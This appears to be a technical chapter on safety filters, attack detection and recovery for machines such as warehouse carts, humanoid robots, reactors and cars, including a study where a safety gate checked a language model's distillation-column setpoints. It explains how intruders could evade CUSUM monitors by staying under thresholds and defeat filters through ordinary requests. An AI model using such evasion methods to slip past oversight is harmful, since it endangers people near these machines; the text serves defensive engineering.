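The filter looks for the command closest to the requested one, among those that the machine can carry out and that satisfy a safety condition. If there are several motors, it measures closeness by adding up the squared differences for each motor, usually with a weight for each.

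Suppose a warehouse cart is moving at 1.5 metres per second when a box falls in front of it. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the cart at 1.5 m/s². The designers want it to stop at least 0.25 metres from the box.

| Symbol | Meaning | On the cart |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | The state of the machine | Distance to the box *d* and speed *v* |
| *u*ᵣ | The command that the controller requests | 0, meaning keep the same speed |
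| *u* | The command that the filter sends | An acceleration, negative when braking |
| *U* | The commands that the machine can carry out | No braking harder than 1.5 m/s² |
| φ(*x*) | A danger score, zero or less while the state is safe | 0.25 + 0.2*v* + *v*²/2*a* − *d*, where *a* is the stored braking rate |
| φ̇(*x*, *u*) | How fast the score changes under command *u* | *v* + *u*(0.2 + *v*/*a*) |
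| λ | How quickly the score may approach zero | 5 per second |

The condition lets the score φ rise quickly while it is well below zero. The closer φ gets to zero, the more slowly it can rise, and at zero it cannot rise. If φ is already positive, it has to fall. Engineers call a score used this way a control barrier function, though many papers reverse its sign.

The cart travels 0.3 metres while the brakes respond and another 0.75 metres before it stops, 1.05 metres in all. With the 0.25-metre margin, φ reaches zero at 1.30 metres. The next table gives the filter's first command for boxes that land at different distances when the controller commands constant speed.

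| Box lands at | φ | What the filter sends |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | −0.70 | The request, unchanged |
| 1.45 m | −0.15 | Braking at 0.63 m/s² |
| 1.30 m | 0 | Braking at 1.25 m/s² |
| 1.20 m | 0.10 | No command satisfies the condition, which calls for 1.67 m/s² |

With the box at 1.20 metres, the optimisation has no solution, although full braking would still stop the cart 15 centimetres from the box. The designers therefore have to decide in advance what the filter does when there is no solution. Full braking is the obvious choice for the cart, but there may be no obvious choice for a machine with many joints.

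### One altered number

The simplest filter for this cart does nothing until φ reaches zero and then brakes as hard as it can. It starts braking at 1.30 metres, and the cart stops 0.25 metres from the box.

Suppose an intruder doubles the stored braking rate *a* to 3 m/s² and changes nothing else. The filter now calculates a stopping distance of 0.3 + 0.375 metres, adds the margin and starts braking when the box is 0.925 metres away. The cart can still only brake at 1.5 m/s². After the 0.2-second delay, it has 0.625 metres left, and it hits the box at √(2.25 − 2 × 1.5 × 0.625), or about 0.6 metres per second.

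The filter's program is unchanged, so a signature check that covers only the program would not detect the damage. The damaged filter still removes about five-sixths of the collision's energy, but the cart's makers had promised that there would be no collision.

A wet floor can have the same effect without an intruder. If the tyres can brake at only 0.75 m/s², a filter that still assumes 1.5 m/s² lets the cart hit the box at about 0.9 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model do not hold when the real machine differs significantly from the model.

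### What a filter needs to withstand an intruder

Sha's design must tolerate faults in the complex controller. An intruder can also target the filter itself, so the filter needs separate hardware or protected memory, sensor readings that the intruder can't falsify, and parameters that nobody can change over the network. The filter must also run after all other software that commands the actuators, and the machine must have a recoverable state to return to.

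Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. Both requirements can fail if the two share an operating system. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), safety is guaranteed only if the safety controller and decision module run in every control cycle, so the guarantee is lost if an operating-system fault crashes either one. An intruder who controls the operating system can switch both off.

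After the discovery of Stuxnet, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, adapted Simplex to defend against malware. They put the safety controller and decision module on a separate programmable chip, out of reach of malware in the complex controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) instead runs learned components and safety-critical functions on one chip, in separate domains kept apart by a hypervisor, a small program that divides up a computer. This saves on hardware, but a flaw in the hypervisor would expose both domains.

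Sensors are harder to separate because good ones are expensive and the complex controller needs them too. If an intruder adds half a metre to the reported distance, the cart's filter acts when the box is only 0.80 metres away, and the cart hits it at about 0.9 metres per second. *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities* (2025) describes how to design a second controller that improves safety when an attacker controls some sensors and actuators, but the method assumes that a known subset of the sensors is not under attack. Designers have to ensure this, for example by wiring one distance sensor directly to the filter.

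A second copy of the same sensor and software would not be enough, because a printed sign that misleads one camera model will probably mislead an identical one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy leaves a system open to correlated faults, which are common in learned components, and recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

A maker could protect the parameters by storing them in memory that accepts changes only through a physical switch on the machine. This is inconvenient for an operator who replaces the brake pads on 500 carts and wants to update every *a* from the office. A compromise is to allow remote updates, but only within a range fixed in the filter. If the cart's brakes have never achieved more than 1.6 m/s², a stored value of 3 m/s² can only be an error or an intrusion.

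A filter inside a robot's official controller would not receive the commands of an intruder who drives the motors directly, as intruders can on a Unitree humanoid. A filter in the motor drive would, but a drive typically has data only on its own joint's position, speed and current, so it can limit the joint's speed but can't detect a person standing in the way. Designers probably need both a simple limit in the drive and a filter with more data above it.

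#### A safe state that needs software

The cart's fallback state is a standstill. A humanoid robot has no equivalent that works without software, because it falls over without power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap", because machinery safety standards assume that removing power makes a machine harmless.

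Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a small work cell in which a Unitree G1 robot moved one-inch cubes. A light curtain covered the open side. If somebody broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stand still. The robot was also supposed to stand still if it lost the connection.

The engineers could use existing methods to assess the system up to the point where the stop order left the controller. They cite a comparable Siemens system in which detecting the problem and deciding to stop fail dangerously about six times in a billion hours. They had no such figure for the robot's response. The order went to software on the robot's onboard computer, which has no safety rating, and that software sent a halt request to the balancing program. The engineers do not claim that the whole chain meets a certified safety level.

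Their analysis concerns faults, but the gap matters more against an intruder. An intruder with access to the computer that controls walking, which Olivier Laflamme reached on the same model, could probably make the robot ignore the stop order. The light curtain and safety controller would then not protect a person who walked into the cell. Cutting the power would still stop the robot, but it would fall.

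### A gate on a distillation column

Filters can also check decisions that take effect slowly. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tests a filter on a simulated distillation column. A language model chose new purity setpoints every five minutes but never commanded a valve, and conventional controllers adjusted the flows to reach those setpoints.

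Before each new pair of setpoints took effect, a gate copied the state of the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with them, and checked the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuator settings. If the copy broke a limit, the gate blocked the new setpoints, kept the last accepted ones, and recorded which limit was broken and by how much. The gate contains no machine learning, so anyone with the same simulation can reproduce its decisions.

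Rosenthal compared four arrangements: simple controllers with fixed setpoints, a model-based controller, the model-based controller under the language model, and the same arrangement with the gate added. Without the gate, the language model brought the column to its specification from an unusual starting point with a little over a third of the accumulated error of the model-based controller alone. When the column was already on specification and the feed changed, the language model's error was about ten times that of the model-based controller alone.

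Much of that came from the language model mistaking the disturbed product for a new target. When the feed flow rose by 20% at one operating point, it did this in 6 of 10 runs and followed the column away from its specification. With the gate, the median accumulated error there fell from 6.4 to 0.49, close to the model-based controller's error of about 0.38 across the test grid.

#### What the gate blocked

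In the main test, the gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590.

| Outcome of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a poor setpoint with the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier accepted setpoint | 51 |

Only 56 of the 590 blocks were unrelated to an awkward choice in the set-up. The specification called for a top product of 99% purity, which was also the upper limit. In normal operation, the conventional controllers settled less than 0.07 percentage points above the target, so the gate blocked the proposal. At least 262 of the 318 useful corrections therefore came from this small excess, and the gate prevented worse setpoints more or less by accident. At one operating point, it rejected the specification itself in the first cycle, which ended all 50 runs.

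The gate also could not return the column to specification. Its fallback was the last accepted setpoint, and by the time it blocked anything, the language model had already moved that setpoint some way from the specification. The early steps of each drift passed the check because each one looked harmless over the next 30 minutes, and only the sequence of steps was dangerous. No run that Rosenthal examined for recovery, with or without the gate, returned to specification within the hour.

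An intruder could exploit this gap by moving a setpoint a little at a time. The gate would probably still prevent the worst outcomes, as it did with the language model, but the plant could run off specification for as long as the intruder stayed within the limits.

Rosenthal proposes keeping the specification slightly inside the limits, and the offset he measured suggests by how much. He also proposes waiting for the column to settle before judging a first proposal, and using a fallback that can steer back to the specification. He tested none of these remedies. He did test adding one sentence to the language model's instructions to remove an ambiguity about its goal, and the drift went from 6 runs in 10 to none. This is an easy fix when unclear instructions cause the drift, but it does not protect against a compromised model.

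The results come from one independent researcher, who tested one simulated column, mostly with one language model. The gate's forecasts were unrealistically good because it made them with the same simulation that stood in for the plant. A real column would differ from the gate's simulation, so the gate would need wider margins.

### Seven filters on a humanoid

The gate on the distillation column could look 30 minutes ahead, but the filters researchers have developed for humanoid robots usually consider only the next command. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that someone can defeat these filters with ordinary requests, without tampering with anything.

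In one example, a hospital robot is delivering medicine when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water. The robot fetches the water and then resumes the delivery. Both tasks are harmless on their own. But after the errand, the arm starts its next movement from a different position and at a different speed, and the safety filter can no longer prevent a collision.

All seven filters in the study use a danger score like the cart's. Some act only when the score reaches zero, while the control barrier filters constrain the score at all times. Four of the seven may relax the safety condition when no command satisfies it, so they can always output a command. Bao and colleagues found requests that defeated each filter in simulation. In this first test, they chose both the request and the position of a single obstacle, so the results show that failures exist but not how common they are.

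The researchers then picked one failure at random for each filter and reproduced the scene with a real Unitree G1, which moved only its upper body past a stationary obstacle. All seven failures occurred again. They did not test walking or moving obstacles, partly because a collision could ruin a robot worth $50,000.

#### Why the filters failed

In the case that Bao and colleagues examined most closely, the filter detected the obstacle and correctly commanded the arm to move away, but the arm was moving too fast for the correction to take effect in time. The filter's setting for how quickly the danger score must fall was too low for that speed. Raising the setting prevented the collision, but raising it further made the robot fail again because the filter commanded a correction that the motors could not deliver.

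The right range for a safety filter's setting can be narrow. Suppose the setting is the deceleration that the filter demands from a simplified robot arm, which is 10 centimetres from a shelf and has motors that can manage at most 8 m/s².

| Speed of the arm | Deceleration needed to stop in time | Settings that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.25 m/s² | 1.25 to 8 |
| 1.0 m/s | 5 m/s² | 5 to 8 |
| 1.3 m/s | 8.45 m/s² | None |

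The range also depends on which part of the arm is closest to the obstacle. In the case Bao and colleagues studied, the closest point switched between the wrist and the elbow, and the motors can't move both equally well. A value that works for one pose may fail in the next, and there is no general method for choosing values that suit every task and room.

These filters never establish that a state with an acceptable score is recoverable in the Simplex sense. Checking this is feasible for the cart, whose state is a distance and a speed. With 100 possible values for each, there are 10,000 combinations to check. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, which makes 10²⁸ combinations at the same resolution, without counting obstacles.

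#### How strong the evidence is

The abstract reports that the researchers' automated search produced three times as many successful attacks as a simple baseline, but the introduction gives the figure as 1.86 times. The results support the lower figure, with 3,277 successes against 1,760 for random requests. The paper's text also gives the number of test scenarios as 35, but the totals fit 40.

The baseline is the more worrying number for safety. In scenarios that the researchers already knew to be vulnerable, a randomly chosen request made the robot collide or get stuck 35% of the time. A visitor with no bad intentions could therefore cause a failure, and an investigator would find it hard to tell a failure like this from an attack, since every request in the robot's log would be legitimate.

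Bao and colleagues do not know how many real rooms and tasks are vulnerable, but they say many are not. Their attacker has to know the filter, its settings, the layout of the room and the robot's current task. They also assumed that the robot lets new requests interrupt a schedule, and they left out its cameras and mapping software, whose errors might spoil an attack or cause other failures.

The filters are not yet part of any humanoid robot's standard software, according to the paper, so there is no product to patch. The researchers plan to work with the filters' developers to warn anyone who may have adopted them.

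### Remedies

The quickest remedy Bao and colleagues suggest is to forbid new requests from interrupting tasks already scheduled. An attacker could then no longer choose the robot's next task and would have to guess it. The robot would also be less useful, because it would have to finish all its scheduled deliveries before fetching a glass of water.

They also suggest a monitor that halts the robot when it touches something. This would limit injury but not prevent contact, and an ordinary emergency stop could make the robot fall, so the monitor needs a stop that adapts to the robot's pose. Ding and colleagues describe one attempt, a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before that becomes impossible. Its prediction is a probability, which is not the kind of guarantee that certification requires.

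Other researchers are working on filters that adjust their settings as the task or surroundings change. These filters should work in a wider range of conditions, but they also give an intruder more to falsify, because their settings depend on what the robot perceives.

Bao and colleagues think the only complete solution is a filter that looks ahead and guarantees that a safe command will still be available later, which they consider an open research problem. Rosenthal's gate looks ahead in a limited way and has minutes for each decision, but a humanoid's filter has to finish within a small fraction of a second.

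Slower movement near obstacles would help in the meantime. In the simplified example, almost any setting works when the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, but none works at 1.3 metres per second. A speed limit in the motor drives would also hold if an intruder took over the software above them. However, it slows all the robot's work near people, so a manufacturer that advertises its robot's speed has a commercial reason to leave it out.

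## Detecting tampering and recovering control

A speed limit in the motor drives restrains a hijacked robot arm, but the people around it may not know that an intruder is controlling it. A person or program has to detect the intrusion and return the machine to trusted control within the time to hazard. Searching for foreign code is not enough, because an intruder can hide it. Engineers who inspected controllers infected with Stuxnet would have seen nothing unusual. But an intruder who wants to damage a machine has to change its motion, pressure or temperature, and a monitor can check those against the laws of physics.

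### Predicting the next measurement

The monitor uses a model to predict the next sensor reading from the machine's current state and latest command. The difference between the prediction and the actual reading is called the residual. Suppose a warehouse cart is moving at 1.5 m/s and its controller orders braking at 1 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the speed sensor should read 1.4 m/s. If it reads 1.49 m/s, the residual is 0.09 m/s, and either the brakes did not act or the reading is false.

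Residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and floors vary. The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold, but an intruder can stay just below the threshold at every step. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, adds the residuals up:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + |*y*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ| − *b*), with an alarm when *S*ₖ > *τ*

Here *y*ₖ is the reading at step *k*, *ŷ*ₖ is the prediction, and *b* is an allowance slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation. The sum *S* starts at zero, and the allowance keeps it near zero in normal operation, but a lasting deviation raises it to the threshold *τ*. According to *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), using past measurements helps most against small, persistent falsifications.

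In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues tested CUSUM on a simulated chemical reactor that normally runs at 2,700 kilopascals and becomes unsafe above 3,000. They first looked for the sensor that most needed protection. False readings of the production rate or the gas mixture never made the reactor unsafe. But when the pressure sensor falsely reported its minimum value, the controller closed a vent to raise the pressure, and the real pressure passed 3,000 kilopascals after about 20 hours.

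The researchers used 10,000 simulated runs without an attack to set the pressure allowance *b* at 4.1 kilopascals, and they chose a threshold *τ* of 10,000. If an intruder halves the pressure reading, each residual is about 1,350, so the sum passes the threshold at the eighth reading. In the simulation, detection took about 40 minutes, and the pressure would have needed about 13 hours to become unsafe.

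Raising the detection threshold makes false alarms exponentially rarer but proportionally lengthens the delay before an attack is detected. A very high threshold can work for a slow reactor, but not for a car that can leave its lane in a second or two.

An intruder who knows the rule can avoid an alarm for *n* readings by falsifying each one by *τ*/*n* + *b*. Over 200 readings that comes to 54 kilopascals, well short of the 300-kilopascal margin between normal operation and danger. Cárdenas and colleagues also simulated an intruder who began with tiny changes and made the largest ones at the end. The monitor missed this attack, but the reactor stayed safe at the chosen thresholds. They warn that many plants are less resilient.

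### Rating a detector by the harm it still allows

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, assume that the intruder knows the model, the detection rule and the threshold, and never sets off an alarm. Every detector then has a detection rate of zero, so they compare detectors by how far an undetected intruder can push the machine per unit of time and by the average time between false alarms. They prefer a time to a percentage because a percentage can make false alarms seem rare. At ten checks a second, a false alarm in 0.1% of checks means one every 100 seconds on average.

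Suppose a monitor in a car compares each position reading only with the one before, after allowing for the car's expected movement. It tolerates a discrepancy of 2 centimetres per step, because position readings jitter by about that much. At ten steps a second, an intruder can shift the estimate sideways by 0.2 metres per second without triggering an alarm. The car follows the false estimate and crosses its 0.8-metre lane margin in 4 seconds. Halving the tolerance would double the time to 8 seconds, but jitter would then set off far more false alarms.

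A check on absolute position closes this gap. Suppose a camera measures the distance to the lane line and sends it to the monitor over a connection the intruder cannot reach. The monitor applies CUSUM to the difference between the camera's measurement and the car's own estimate of that distance, with an allowance of 10 centimetres and a threshold of 50. The table ignores camera noise.

| Time since the drift began | Difference | CUSUM sum |
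|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 cm | 0 |
| 0.8 s | 16 cm | 12 cm |
| 1.0 s | 20 cm | 30 cm |
| 1.2 s | 24 cm | 56 cm, alarm |

When the alarm goes off, the car still has 56 centimetres of margin. An intruder who knows the alarm's settings can hold the difference at 10 centimetres indefinitely without triggering it, but this does little harm in a lane 3.5 metres wide. A difference of 20 centimetres would trigger the alarm after about half a second. The check depends on a visible lane line, so it fails on a snow-covered road.

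Urbina and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule on a room-sized water treatment plant in Singapore. They falsified the level reading of a tank that overflows if the true level is 30 centimetres higher than reported. Under a rule that judged each reading separately, attacks could spill a large amount of water without being detected unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. CUSUM prevented the overflow at a setting that gave about one false alarm every 170 minutes. That rate is rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would have included only about three false alarms. Most of the earlier studies they surveyed had judged each reading separately.

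The plant's acidity was harder to protect because its response to chemical dosing is delayed and nonlinear. When the detector used a simple model, an intruder could lower the pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the plant's filters, in under three minutes. The best model extended this to more than five minutes. Given enough time, the intruder succeeded against every model, so on this process the detector could only delay the damage until another defence acted.

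Falsified actuator commands are harder to hide than falsified sensor readings. To stay hidden in a simulated power grid, an intruder had to predict how customers' demand would change the grid's frequency. A controller that accumulates past errors eventually corrected the tampering, though the frequency could swing widely first.

All these monitors fail against an intruder who controls every sensor and actuator. The intruder can drive the machine anywhere while reporting exactly the readings the model predicts, so the residual stays at zero. Detection therefore requires at least one measurement that the intruder cannot alter.

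### Other ways to detect tampering

#### Test signals

Stuxnet played back recordings of normal operation, so a monitor that checked only for abnormal readings would not detect the attack. In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli of Carnegie Mellon University proposed adding a small random signal to the controller's commands. Genuine readings then contain a faint response to that signal, so a monitor can detect an old recording by the absence of that response.

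Suppose a monitor randomly raises or lowers a cart's speed by 1 centimetre per second, and the speed sensor has a random error of 5 centimetres per second. The error hides this change in any single reading. If the monitor averages 400 readings, after reversing the sign of those taken while the signal lowered the speed, the error shrinks to 5/√400, or 0.25 centimetres per second, which is small enough for a genuine response of 1 to stand out. With the alarm set at half the expected response, the monitor misses about 2% of replayed recordings and raises a false alarm in about 2% of tests of genuine readings. At ten readings a second, each test takes 40 seconds, so false alarms occur roughly every half hour. Tests four times as long would reduce this to about one false alarm every two months.

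The method is too slow for a car that is leaving its lane, but it suits a slow industrial process. The signal also constantly disturbs the machine slightly. An intruder who can read the commands, perhaps because the controller itself is compromised, can calculate the response the signal should produce and add it to the false readings.

#### Rules that normal operation obeys

An invariant is a relationship that holds whenever a machine works properly. In a water tank, for example, the change in volume equals the inflow minus the outflow. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses this balance to check a learned model of the Singapore plant, because an intruder might corrupt the model's training data but cannot alter the conservation of mass. The monitor tolerates a mismatch of 0.35 cubic metres an hour, about 14% of the normal inflow. In a tank with a base of 1.5 square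 metres, a hidden error of that size would raise the water by 23 centimetres an hour, using up a 30-centimetre margin in about 80 minutes.

A program can also learn invariants from records of normal operation, which saves engineers from writing hundreds by hand. It will learn some that held only by coincidence, such as two pumps running together all week. If an intruder was already tampering with the system when the recording began, the program will learn the effects of the tampering as normal.

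#### Recovered controller logic

*SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a controller's rules from the sensor readings it receives and the commands it sends. Many plant operators may not share a controller's program with outside security firms, and some cannot see it themselves because it belongs to the supplier. SRLR tries mathematical formulas, keeps those that reproduce the recorded commands, and favours short ones. It can also split the record into operating modes. On a simulated power-grid controller that changes mode when the error reaches 0.1, it estimated the threshold at 0.0979.

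The researchers then obtained 15 rules from recordings of seven days of normal operation at the Singapore plant. Each rule predicts from sensor readings whether a particular pump or valve should be on, and a mismatch with its actual state triggers an alarm. In one test attack, an intruder switched off a pump that its rule predicted should be on. Because the rule is a readable formula, an operator can see which pump is in the wrong state and which readings led to the prediction.

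The plant's records also contain four days with 36 attacks. In 11 of them, the intruder altered readings that no pump or valve consistently depended on. The recovered logic could not reveal these attacks, so the researchers added simple range checks, such as an alarm for a tank level outside the values seen in normal operation. The method also does not cover complicated logic with dozens of branches, and it would work poorly on a safety system that never had to act during the recording, because it would have no commands to learn from.

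#### Fingerprints and sensor checks on a model car

Tsai and colleagues tested two detectors on a small self-driving test vehicle. One computes cryptographic fingerprints of the object-recognition model and its settings while the vehicle drives and compares them with a protected copy. The other uses machine learning to recognise when somebody is blinding the depth camera with a laser.

#### Detection and false alarm rates

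| Method | Source | Tested on | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, reactor | Cárdenas and colleagues | Simulation | Halved pressure reading, in about 40 minutes | None in 1,000 runs of 40 hours |
| CUSUM, water tank | Urbina and colleagues | Real test plant | Does not apply, as the attacks stay hidden by design | One about every 170 minutes |
| Recovered logic, power grid | SRLR | Simulation | 97% to 99.6% of attack readings | At most 0.25% of alarms |
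| Recovered logic, water plant | SRLR | Recordings from a real test plant | 72% of attack readings | 0.7% of normal readings |
| Fingerprint check | Tsai and colleagues | Real model car | Every alteration | Not reported |
| Laser detector | Tsai and colleagues | Real model car | 89% of attack readings | About 22% of normal readings |

The rows are not directly comparable because the attacks differ. For SRLR, the drop from the simulated grid to the real plant is probably a better guide to ordinary use than either figure alone. The plant records one reading a second, so a false alarm rate of 0.7% amounts to about ten minutes of false alarms a day. Some of these came just after a real attack, while the water level was still returning to normal. The researchers report the best score over all alarm thresholds, so an operator who has to choose a threshold in advance would probably do worse. Their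 higher figure of 92% counts an attack as detected if a single alarm occurs during it, which is reasonable for a long attack but does not measure how quickly the alarm came.

The laser detector's 22% false alarm rate follows from the precision and detection rate that Tsai and colleagues report for their whole data set. They also report a 3.98% false alarm rate with no missed attacks, but only for one part of the data, which has a different mix of normal and attack readings. Both rates are too high to let the detector stop a car based on a single reading.

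### Recovering control

An alarm is useful only if the machine, or somebody responsible for it, can do something better than carry on.

#### Working without a suspect sensor

If the monitor can identify the false sensor, the controller can ignore it. When two sensors disagree, identifying the false one requires a third measurement or a model. Cárdenas and colleagues designed their system to replace a suspect reading with their model's estimate after an alarm. This kept the reactor safe in the simulated run with the halved pressure reading. They intended the replacement only as a temporary measure until an operator could investigate, and thought the operator might have a couple of hours.

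A moving car has only seconds to respond when it stops trusting its position sensors. Suppose it is travelling at 20 metres per second along the middle of a straight lane. It can still steer by its gyroscope, which measures how fast the car is turning. If the gyroscope is wrong by 0.1 degrees per second, the car slowly veers, and its side crosses the lane line after about 7 seconds. Steering by the gyroscope therefore gives the car just enough time to stop.

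#### Switching to another controller

If the controller is compromised, a fallback controller that the same intruder has not altered has to take over. In the model car, the fingerprint check detected an altered file 0.030 seconds after the change, and the vehicle restored the trusted files in another 0.002 seconds. A full-size car at motorway speed would travel about one metre in those 0.032 seconds. The model car also switched to a backup perception program and kept driving. In another run, it stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack.

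These times are probably the best case. Tsai and colleagues tested checks every 1, 3 and 5 seconds, and an alteration made just after one check could go unnoticed until the next. They triggered only five alterations in each condition. The fingerprint program also ran on the computer under attack, so an intruder with full control of that computer might switch it off. Restoring a file does not remove the intruder, who can alter it again.

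#### The minimal risk manoeuvre

When a road vehicle can no longer drive safely, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, a planned sequence of movements that takes it to its minimal risk condition. UN Regulation No. 157 sets out one version for cars that keep their own lane without the driver steering. The car asks the driver to take over and waits at least 10 seconds. If the driver does not respond, it switches on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. Stopping from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres.

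Braking harder gives errors less time to grow. In the gyroscope example, a car braking to a stop from 20 metres per second drifts 58 centimetres sideways at 2 m/s² and 15 centimetres at 4 m/s². Both drifts are within the 0.8-metre margin. The gentler stop is less likely to surprise the driver behind, so the better choice depends on the traffic as well as the sensors.

Stopping in the lane needs the least information, while pulling over relies on position data that may be false. A manufacturer can prepare several stopping manoeuvres and let the car choose the best one that its remaining trusted sensors support. The car also needs brakes and steering that still work if the main computer fails, usually through a second computer with its own power supply.

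#### Human and remote takeover

The UN regulation gives a driver 10 seconds to take over because the driver may have stopped watching the road. A false steering command leaves far less time, so the car has to protect itself before a person can help. A person is more useful after the car has stopped, when they can judge whether it is safe to move again.

For a driverless car, that person is usually in a remote centre, and the intruder may have used the same connection to get in. A remote instruction to resume driving would then be no evidence that the car is safe. An engineer beside the car can disconnect it from the network before it resumes driving, but every stopped car in a fleet may need such a visit at the same time.

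#### Restarting from trusted software

A restart clears malware that exists only in a computer's memory, as it would have cleared Triton. If malware may also have altered the stored program, the computer has to load a copy that the intruder could not change.

A machine runs without its control computer while that computer restarts. If the restart takes 20 seconds, a reactor that warms by 2 °C a minute gains less than 1 °C, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 600 metres. A car therefore has to stop before the restart or switch to a second computer.

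Restarting also does not close off the intruder's way in, and it can erase the evidence, as it did at the Polish heating plant. If there is time, it makes sense to disconnect the network and copy the memory before restarting.

### The cost of a false alarm

To test how their automatic response handled false alarms, Cárdenas and colleagues lowered the thresholds to a tenth of their original values and ran the reactor 1,000 times without an attack. The pressure monitor raised 106 false alarms, and each time the controller switched to the model's estimate. The pressure never exceeded 2,794 kilopascals, compared with 2,757 in runs without alarms. False alarms did almost no harm on this reactor, so an operator could choose a sensitive monitor. Urbina and colleagues suggest judging every automatic response by the harm it does when the alarm is false.

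Stopping a car by mistake can cause a crash. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops each car once in 1,000 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 10 hours a day. That makes 3,650 false stops a year. If one in 10,000 of them leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes a crash about every three years, so it has to prevent at least that many to be worthwhile. If one car a year suffers a real intrusion, staff will see thousands of false alarms for each genuine one and may start to dismiss them, as the operators at Petro Rabigh did.

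A defence can disturb a plant even when it raises no alarm. Some defences keep changing the network addresses of a plant's devices so that an intruder cannot map them, and a badly timed change can interrupt a control loop. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues tested one published scheme of this kind in 50 runs, and it pushed a water plant outside its safe range five times. Their own version first predicts the physical effect of each change and cancels the risky ones. It kept the plant within the safe range in every run, but they calculate that with only 50 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

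Designers can have the car slow down and leave more room on a first alarm, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and stop only if a separate check also detects a problem. If each of two independent monitors gives a one-minute false alarm every 1,000 hours, their false alarms overlap about once in 30 million hours, or once in eight years for the whole fleet. Heavy rain could trigger false alarms in both monitors at once, so overlaps would be more frequent in practice. Requiring two alarms also lets an intruder prevent the stop by silencing one monitor. When a hazard can develop very quickly, as with a false steering command, the car may have to stop on a single alarm, which would cause more false stops.

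## Engineering safety and security together

A monitor reacts to an intrusion that has already begun. Engineers can act earlier, during design, by working out which commands would be dangerous and making them hard or impossible to give. Safety and security engineers have usually done this work separately, and they rate risk differently.

### Two ways of rating risk

Hazard analysis starts from the accidents a machine could cause and rates each one by severity and likelihood. The road vehicle standard ISO 26262, for example, scores a malfunction from 1 to 3 for the injuries it could cause, from 1 to 4 for exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters), and from 1 to 3 for how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm. The standard's table of results is equivalent to adding the scores. A total of 10 requires the strictest development process, level D, and totals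 of 9, 8 and 7 require levels C, B and A.

Threat analysis starts from what an attacker might target and rates each attack by impact and feasibility. In ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard for road vehicles, impact covers financial, operational and privacy damage as well as safety. One method in the standard rates feasibility by scoring the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would take.

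Suppose a steering fault could kill someone, no driver could correct it, and it matters only on ice, where the vehicle spends less than 1% of its driving time. The fault scores 3 for severity, 2 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which gives level B. But an intruder who can produce the same false steering command can wait for ice, so the rarity of ice gives no protection. With the top exposure score of 4, the same hazard is level D.

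### Why likelihood does not carry over

*The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Blokland and Reniers, 2020) distinguishes safety from security by the data available for each. Similar accidents happen in different places, so engineers can count them and predict how often they will happen. Attackers keep inventing new tactics, so past counts are a poor guide to future attacks, and the paper suggests tools such as game theory instead.

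*Safety Versus Security in Aviation* (Wipf, 2020) breaks down a rescue helicopter flight that relies on satellite navigation in poor visibility into 10 seconds of takeoff, 5 minutes of departure, 45 minutes of cruising and 5 minutes of approach. Wipf rates takeoff as highly critical and cruising as the least critical. A brief random disturbance during the flight would fall in the cruise about 82% of the time and in the takeoff about 0.3% of the time, but someone with a jammer beside the landing pad can time the disturbance to coincide with takeoff.

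Attackers also adapt to defences. Suppose nine in ten known attacks on a car model came through its phone link and one in ten through the diagnostic port. If these were component faults, repairing the phone link would eliminate 90% of them. But attackers who find the phone link closed may try the port instead, so the repair may prevent a smaller share of attacks.

Feasibility ratings avoid this mistake, but they can suddenly become outdated. When Andreas Makris published the encryption keys that Unitree's robots shared, an attack that had required skilled analysis became much easier, although the robots had not changed. It is therefore reasonable to use a low feasibility rating when deciding what to fix first, but the rating is a weak reason to leave a lethal hazard unprotected. For the worst hazards, it is safer to assume that an intruder will get in and ask what would still prevent the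 harm.

### Starting from unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method associated with Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended it to deliberate attacks under the name STPA-Sec. The method focuses on the system states that lead to losses rather than on threats.

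The team first lists the losses it cannot accept and the hazards that lead to them. It then draws the control structure, a diagram of what commands what and what information comes back. Next it takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe. For a warehouse cart's brakes, there are four possibilities:

- The cart does not brake when a person is in front of it.
- It brakes hard in a bend, and its tall load falls off.
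- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes too soon, on a ramp.

Only then does the team ask what could cause each of these, and only at that point do intruders enter the analysis.

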